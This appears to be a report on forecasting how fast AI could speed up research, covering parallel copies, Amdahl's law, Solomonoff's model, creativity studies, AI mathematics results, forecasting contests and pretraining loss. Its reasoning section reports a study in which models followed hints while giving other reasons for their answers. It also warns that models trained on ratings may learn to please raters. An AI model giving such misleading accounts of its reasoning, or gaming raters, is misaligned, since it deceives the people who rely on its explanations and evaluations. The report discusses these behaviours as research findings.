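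Running more copies of a model can help a great deal with a problem that each copy has a small chance of solving, but not with one that none of them can solve. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently, then 100 copies have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is usually lower. Extra copies help most with verifiable tasks, where a computer can pick out the correct answer.

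The other large assumption is about coordination. Economists who model research often include an effect where twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this a stepping-on-toes effect. The models raise the number of researchers to a power no greater than 1. If that power were one half, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast.

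Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that a machine with several times the capacity would be far more than several times as productive, because its parts could share every detail of their work, whereas scientists have to put their ideas into words. He had no measurements to support this. Copies of today's language models mostly communicate by exchanging text, much as people do, so for now it seems safer to assume that output grows more slowly than the number of copies.

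### Amdahl's law and the waiting that remains

Even well-coordinated copies can't speed up every part of a project. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project 50 times faster. The whole project then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.016) ≈ 4.6 times faster. If the project used to take 100 days, the faster part shrinks from 80 days to 1.6 and the rest still takes 20, for a total of 21.6 days. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another 1.6 days.

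Physical experiments often make up most of the project time that faster AI doesn't shorten. A laboratory might spend four weeks designing a drug experiment, twelve weeks waiting for the drug's effects on mice, and four weeks analysing the results. If AI does the design and analysis 50 times faster, those eight weeks become a little over one day. The wait for the mice still takes twelve weeks, so the whole project goes only 1.6 times faster.

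With enough laboratories, many copies could run experiments side by side. That would produce more results per year, but it wouldn't speed up a project in which each experiment depends on the one before. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, but a more intelligent system might choose a better experiment that settles the question in six weeks, which would make the same project go 3.2 times faster. In this example, better judgement nearly doubles the gain, while thinking even faster adds almost nothing.

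Ord expects every route to better AI to require some minimum amount of time. Today, redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades.

### Solomonoff's model of accelerating research

Some forecasts also assume that faster AI speeds up the research that makes AI faster. Solomonoff worked out an early version of this idea in 1985, and Ord gives a simplified form. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. In this model, infinitely many doublings take a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

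Solomonoff's own version has money in it as well as speed. It consists of two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on AI machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
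- A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

Spending adds machines to the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster, so the next year's spending buys more machines. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

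Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would match the computer science community, and that they would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036, provided that someone has worked out how to make such machines intelligent. He did not expect a literal infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

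The simplified model's largest omission is the time needed to build things. Its tenth doubling takes 1.4 days, during which someone has to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers. The table compares it with a model in which each doubling includes half a year of manufacturing, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Research time starts at a year and a half and halves with each doubling.

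| Doubling | Research only: time taken | Research only: total | With manufacturing: time taken | With manufacturing: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 1.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 10.5 months | 4.1 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | Just under 4 years | Just over 6 months | 8 years |

With manufacturing included, the pace settles to about two doublings a year. Speeds still grow about a thousandfold in eight years, but they no longer become infinite in a finite time.

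The simplified model also assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of research. Ord points out that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital. If each doubling required twice as much research as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two years. If each required one and a half times as much, the model would reach infinity after eight years instead of four. Physical limits on computing would eventually stop the process in any case.

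Finally, the researchers in the model become faster and more numerous but no better at research. Ord describes more recent models of this kind as efficiency explosions and says they do not model the growth of intelligence itself. He sees them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But that reasoning applies only while hardware, money and experiments keep pace with the research.

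## Creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful, so a random string of letters doesn't qualify, and neither does an exact copy of a good bridge design. The philosopher Margaret Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem unaided has had an idea of the first kind. It is hard to establish that a language model has done the same, because the theorem was in its training data. Forecasts of scientific progress depend on ideas that are new to everyone.

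Boden divided creativity into three kinds:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. An AI would do this if it solved a problem in geometry with a technique from the study of random processes.
- Exploring finds new things within accepted rules. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is an example from the OECD, because it found unexpectedly efficient strategies without any change to the rules of the games.
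- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this in the 19th century when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and found new geometries. An AI would do it if it replaced a field's basic concepts with better ones.

*IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting language models for original ideas. It concludes that the models are excellent at recombining existing knowledge but seem less capable of transforming it. Even if that remains true, AI could speed up most of science, since most discoveries don't overturn a field's concepts.

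### Four ways to test creativity

Divergent-thinking tests ask for many answers to an open question, such as how to use a brick. Scorers typically count the answers and the categories they fall into, and rate how rare each answer is among other people's. Building a wall, a house and a chimney would count as three answers in one category, while using the brick as a doorstop, a hammer and red pigment would count as three answers in three categories, and those answers are probably rarer. The count means little for a model that can list 500 uses in a few minutes, and the model may have been trained on other people's answers to the same question. Another version of the test asks for words with unrelated meanings, and a program that picked nouns at random would do well on it. Neither version checks whether an idea would work.

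Expert ratings cover usefulness as well as novelty, but experts have to guess how an idea would turn out. Replacing the experts with language models saves money but makes the ratings somewhat worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

Researchers can also measure diversity across many answers. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how far apart the lists are. This detects repetition that researchers would miss by rating each idea separately. However, nonsensical answers would also score well if they differed enough from one another.

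Solving an open problem is the most demanding of the four tests, because the model can't have copied the solution. But this test covers only questions that somebody has already asked, and it works best in fields where people can agree that an answer is right.

### Research ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared research ideas from an AI agent with ideas from experts in natural language processing. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. More than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which were the agent's. Reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

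The same team then tested whether the ideas led to good research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic of their choice. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. The table gives average scores out of 10.

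| Measure | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The final difference between the two groups is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each project counts once. It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall score when each review counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

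Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the people working on human ideas each spent about 19 more hours. The agent's tournament is a more likely contributor, because picking the most impressive of thousands of ideas favours those that look better than they are. The experts' ideas had not been through such a filter.

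Reviewers' scores before and after someone tried the ideas were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those reviewers found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. A forecaster who relied on the 2024 ratings would have concluded that AI had overtaken experts at coming up with research ideas. The model in these studies is now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but ratings of untested ideas are still a poor indicator.

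### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

An AI can improve each person's ideas and still leave a field worse off if it gives everyone the same idea. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different idea with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten instead try the same AI-generated idea, which has a 20% chance of success, the field's chance falls to 20%. The AI would have to supply at least five different ideas of that quality to do better than the laboratories did alone.

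There is some evidence of this sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. *IDEAFix* tested whether better prompting would help. Certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas rarer and more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar. Asking several models therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

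Some similarity is inevitable because good answers to the same question often resemble each other, so a fair test compares how similar AI answers are with how similar people's answers are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the spread of AI research ideas with that of ideas in published papers. Researchers are still examining the original finding, as in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

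*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity to base models, which developers have not yet trained to be helpful. If most of it starts there, the similarity may last even if developers change later training.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an experiment, so they can tell good ideas from merely impressive ones much sooner. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it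 tried.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, rather than from huge numbers of agents working on each problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Only 78 of the model's 372 results are counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already rejected the idea that AI's success comes mainly from finding counterexamples. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) also argued that AI could not yet be better than all humans at all of mathematics, because its speed would then have produced a flood of results. Such a flood came two months later, but it doesn't follow that AI is now better than all humans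 at every part of mathematics.

Several of the proofs combine known ideas in ways that surprised specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his own trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods). The model used this trick to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

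Another proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970. To extend that answer to fractions, they needed a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not need one.

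### The invariant subspace problem

The ideas behind one later result are easier to trace. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points all stay within it when the operator moves them. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one invariant line. The invariant subspace problem is the similar question of whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the most natural infinite-dimensional setting, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

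Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert space was yes, then withdrew it after a gap was found. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no.

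Claude built its operator from blocks, each of which acts on a finite-dimensional space and reduces every point to zero if applied enough times. It extended these operators to larger and larger spaces and took the limit. While working on the proof, Claude read OpenAI's October result on a weaker version of the problem on 5 November and borrowed from it. OpenAI's construction separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. But the points that such a projection produces form an invariant subspace, so OpenAI's operator can't settle the full problem. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations, and it had a proof by 14 November.

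*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the formal version through three independent proof checkers, and all three accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem, which a proof checker can't establish by itself.

In Boden's terms, Claude's work was combinational and exploratory. Claude took a recent construction, replaced the part that prevented it from working, and stayed within the field's existing concepts. People have found many important proofs in a similar way.

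### Whether search with a checkable answer is creative

Someone who opens a door by trying every key on a ring hasn't been creative, even if nobody had opened it before. A sceptic can say the same of AI mathematics, because people chose the problem and the model only has to generate answers until one passes a check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain polynomial maps can be reversed, seems to fit this description, since checking such a map takes only routine algebra. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 found it in July 2026. *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, in The Next Web, reports that the announcement was 216 characters long.

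The comparison is flawed because there are too many keys for any computer to try. With just 30 possible symbols in each position, there are about 10³¹⁹ messages of 216 characters. A successful search has to rule out almost all of them without trying them, and people usually say a mathematician who can do that has insight. Mathematicians also try many approaches that fail, and people don't think less of a proof because of the failed attempts that came before it.

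The sceptic has a stronger case about the choice of problems. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. Proving such a theorem from a finished statement would test very little of the creativity that went into it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide for themselves what they want mathematics to become, even after AI proofs of problems as famous as the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

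OpenAI's release reports answers to problems that the model was given, so it doesn't show whether the model could choose good problems itself. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the others, outsiders can't see how many bad ideas the model discarded before it found a good one.

The results are new and valuable, so they are creative by the standard definition. They are much weaker evidence that AI can transform a field or recognise a good idea when there is no way to check it.

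### From proofs to discoveries

A low success rate is acceptable in mathematics because failed attempts use little besides computation. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems. Testing 4,000 research ideas, by contrast, would take 412,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work, at the 103 hours per idea that Si and colleagues recorded. AI agents can now do much of that work when the experiments consist of software, so trends in mathematics may carry over to AI research better than to biology. In fields that need animals or patients, a model has to select promising ideas before anyone tests them.

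Suppose a biology laboratory tests 50 ideas a year and one of them works. If AI handles the coding and analysis well enough for the laboratory to test 150, it makes three discoveries a year. If AI also raises the success rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, it makes 15. Progress in coding and mathematics directly helps the laboratory test more ideas, but it raises the success rate only if creativity grows along with skill at verifiable tasks. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that it does would overestimate the number of discoveries fivefold.

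Repeating the study by Si and colleagues with current models would help show which assumption is right. If creativity grows with verifiable skill, models that can solve famous open problems should now produce research ideas whose scores stay high after someone tries them.

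## Reasoning and judgement

"Rationalisation" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean bringing conclusions into line with reasons and evidence, as when a doctor drops a diagnosis after a test rules it out. It can also mean inventing reasons for a decision afterwards, as when a manager hires a friend and then cites the friend's experience to justify it. Forecasters want to know how well AI draws conclusions from evidence, but a good measure also has to detect invented reasons, which can read just as well as real ones.

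### Checking whether stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is honest by changing something that an honest explanation would mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had picked answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases the models gave different reasons for the answer, often at greater length.

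Grading those explanations would have given the models credit for reasoning that didn't produce their answers. A forecaster might then expect the same performance on real problems, which come without hints.

### Deduction, updating and judgement

Reasoning covers at least three abilities:

- Deduction is drawing conclusions that have to be true if the premises are true.
- Updating is changing a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives.
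- Judgement is weighing considerations when no quick check exists, as in deciding whether a research question deserves a year's work.

Deduction is the easiest kind of reasoning to test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem shows that the top models can now produce deductions that specialists had sought for decades. Ordinary logic puzzles are too easy to distinguish between such models.

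A forecaster who knows how strong a piece of evidence is can use probability theory to calculate the correct update. Suppose she gives a government a 20% chance of falling this year, and then a coalition partner threatens to leave. If such threats occur in 60% of the years in which a government falls and 15% of the years in which it survives, the threat is four times as likely in a year when the government falls. The odds of a fall therefore rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A forecaster who moved only to 25% would be underreacting.

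In real life nobody knows these percentages exactly. Researchers instead ask for probabilities of future events, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should happen.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

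| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A confident forecast scores well when it is right and very badly when it is wrong, which gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

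Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless, with a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. She is equally well calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.09, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

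### People against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots (AI systems that submit forecasts automatically) predict the same events. One of these, the Metaculus Cup, is held every season and has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. When that cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

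De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results. One difficulty is that people who answer few questions have little chance of a high rank. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 participants in the summer 2025 cup. It also came 37th among the 51 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the other active participants finished above it and all 500 of the less active ones finished below it.

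Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score for each season so far:

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
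| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Metaculus bases these scores on logarithms instead of squares, so −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this is effectively a tie. But in the individual rankings, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals, so the tie applies only to the best AI forecasters.

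The professionals' lead appeared to widen until mid-2025, although each of those early scores had a margin of error of about ten points either way. It then almost disappeared within a year. Anyone who had extended the trend in mid-2025 would have expected the professionals to stay comfortably ahead.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters last submitted predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

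### Analysis in place of judgement

De Neufville thinks that AI judgement is still generally worse than people's, even though AI tied with professionals on questions about politics, which seem to call for judgement. He concludes that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. Human forecasters often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on detailed research and on how often similar events have happened before. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

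If he is right, success at forecasting will carry over better to problems that more research helps solve than to problems with few precedents and little to look up, such as choosing a direction for a new field. AI forecasters are also sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, and extra research may not fix these weaknesses.

### Work with no answer key

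Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, but much research work is never shown to be clearly one or the other. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues cover both this kind of work and checkable tasks. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. The change suggests real improvement, but the two grades are ordinal, so forecasters can't extrapolate a rate of progress from them.

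In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of such arguments in September, as one of five tasks for judging how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. The task is relevant because AI researchers also have to decide which of several plausible arguments is sound before any experiment can settle the matter.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe that dataset in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. It covers what they call conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating. Having models rate arguments avoids the need for a right answer, since people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection misses the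 point.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including strength, correctness and clarity, and then gave it an overall rating. One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

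One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05 overall. The premise only reports a belief, and someone can accept the report without accepting any moral claim. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, and wrote several paragraphs of plausible explanation. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

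To score a model, the researchers compare its ranking of each text's critiques with an expert's ranking. For each pair the model puts in the wrong order, they add the difference between the expert's two ratings, then divide the total by the number of all the pairs. If an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, a model that swaps only the last two gets an error of 0.1/3, or about 0.03. A model that swaps only the first two gets 0.6/3, or 0.2, so confusing a good critique with a poor one adds six times as much error as misordering the two poor ones.

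The 2025 models with greater general capabilities tended to score better on the dataset. Thinking at length before answering usually didn't help, although it had brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding.

### How far to trust the raters

These scores depend on the people who supply the ratings. One of the researchers, Emery Cooper, rated almost every critique in the dataset, and the other experts rated far fewer. How closely the experts agree depends on what they are asked to rate. Four experts rated the strength of one critique of an argument about voting systems between 0.55 and 0.94, but their overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. A model could also score well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, while those by language models are disproportionately weak.

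Raters' standards may also change as AI improves. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed AI's abilities. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning not to be swayed by fluent prose, or raising their standards. If raters raise their standards every year, scores can stay flat while models improve. Researchers could check for this by mixing old answers with new ones and seeing whether the old ones now receive lower marks.

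Some evidence of poor judgement comes from watching models at work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tried before had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### Why the gap matters for forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) describes the tendency of benchmarks to use easily checked tasks as a selection bias that leaves out the messiness of real work. A forecaster who knows about this bias still has to estimate how much difference it makes, which can be a lot even if a model is equally accurate on easily checked tasks and messy ones.

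Suppose a project has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If a computer can check every step and the model gets three independent tries at each, it completes a step 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and the whole project 92% of the time. If nobody can check the steps, there is no signal for when to try again, and the model gets all ten right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To finish the unchecked project as reliably as the checked one, the model would have to get each step right more than 99% of the time on the first try.

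METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted-access version of Fable 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Whether the gap will last

The gap may only reflect what developers have trained models to do so far, since they began reinforcement learning with work that a computer can score. If they now train models on judgement, it might improve just as quickly.

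The forecasting results give this objection some support, since the best bots started far behind the professionals and caught up in about a year. But forecasting questions eventually resolve, so developers can train models on past questions whose outcomes the models haven't already seen. For conceptual questions, developers need something like expert ratings. Rating a short argument takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so 100,000 ratings would take between 8,000 and 25,000 hours, which a large AI company could easily pay for. The harder problem is that a model trained on ratings may learn to please the raters, and the test would then no longer distinguish good judgement from persuasive writing.

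Checkability also can't explain all of the unevenness in what models can do. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* finds uneven performance even among METR's automatically graded software tasks, although its author made only limited checks of the method.

The objection is probably right that the gap isn't permanent, but it doesn't show when the gap will close. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Until someone does establish one, a forecaster whose target depends on judgement could give two dates, one assuming that judgement keeps pace with checkable work and a later one assuming that it lags, and state how likely each assumption is.

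## Acquiring data and learning from it

Whether AI judgement catches up with checkable work depends partly on data, because models would have to learn judgement from examples, and good examples are scarce. Handling data well involves three different abilities:

- Pattern extraction is finding the regularities in data that someone else has supplied.
- Learning from few examples is picking up a new skill after seeing it a handful of times.
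- Active data collection is working out what information is missing and getting it.

A linguist studying an unfamiliar language can learn about it in three ways. She could listen to a thousand hours of recordings and learn which words tend to follow which. She might use three translated sentences to work out how the language forms plurals. She could also ask a speaker for the one sentence that would show whether her rule is right. Language models are far ahead of people at the first kind of learning, if only because they can process more text than a thousand people could read in their lives, but they are much less clearly ahead at the other two.

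### Prediction as a measure of learning

Developers measure pattern extraction by testing how well a base model predicts text that they kept out of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the start of the sentence and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next and takes its negative natural logarithm. Suppose each word is one token and the probabilities are as follows:

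| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 10% | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 50% | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.30, is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 10. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 16%, the loss falls to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5.

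A good predictor is also a good compressor, because an efficient code uses short labels for likely words and long ones for unlikely words. Storing "chocolate" takes 5.6 bits with the first model and 2.6 with the second.

Prediction can require a good deal of understanding. A model that reliably predicts what follows "17 × 24 =" must be able to multiply. But most tokens are easy to predict, so an important ability may hardly affect the average loss. If one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult inference, and the model's probability for it rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.00045.

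Loss also has no natural threshold for a forecaster to use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### The break in OpenAI's record

Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses, but on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The models were tested on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

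*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity correspondingly falls by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. The ratio between the two slopes depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

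Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, so nearly all of the gain must have come from later stages of training and from longer reasoning.

Part of the curve's shape could be an artefact. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 80 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a 25% higher average loss. If uncorrected, such a change could hide real progress in 2024, though it wouldn't produce a break in 2026. Toby Ord has also raised the possibility of an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

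### Faster research or a backlog

If the break is real, it runs against the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to computation, data and model size. Typically, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed fraction of the loss above some floor. If one tenfold increase cuts this excess loss from 0.50 to 0.45, the next cuts it only to 0.405. METR therefore points out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

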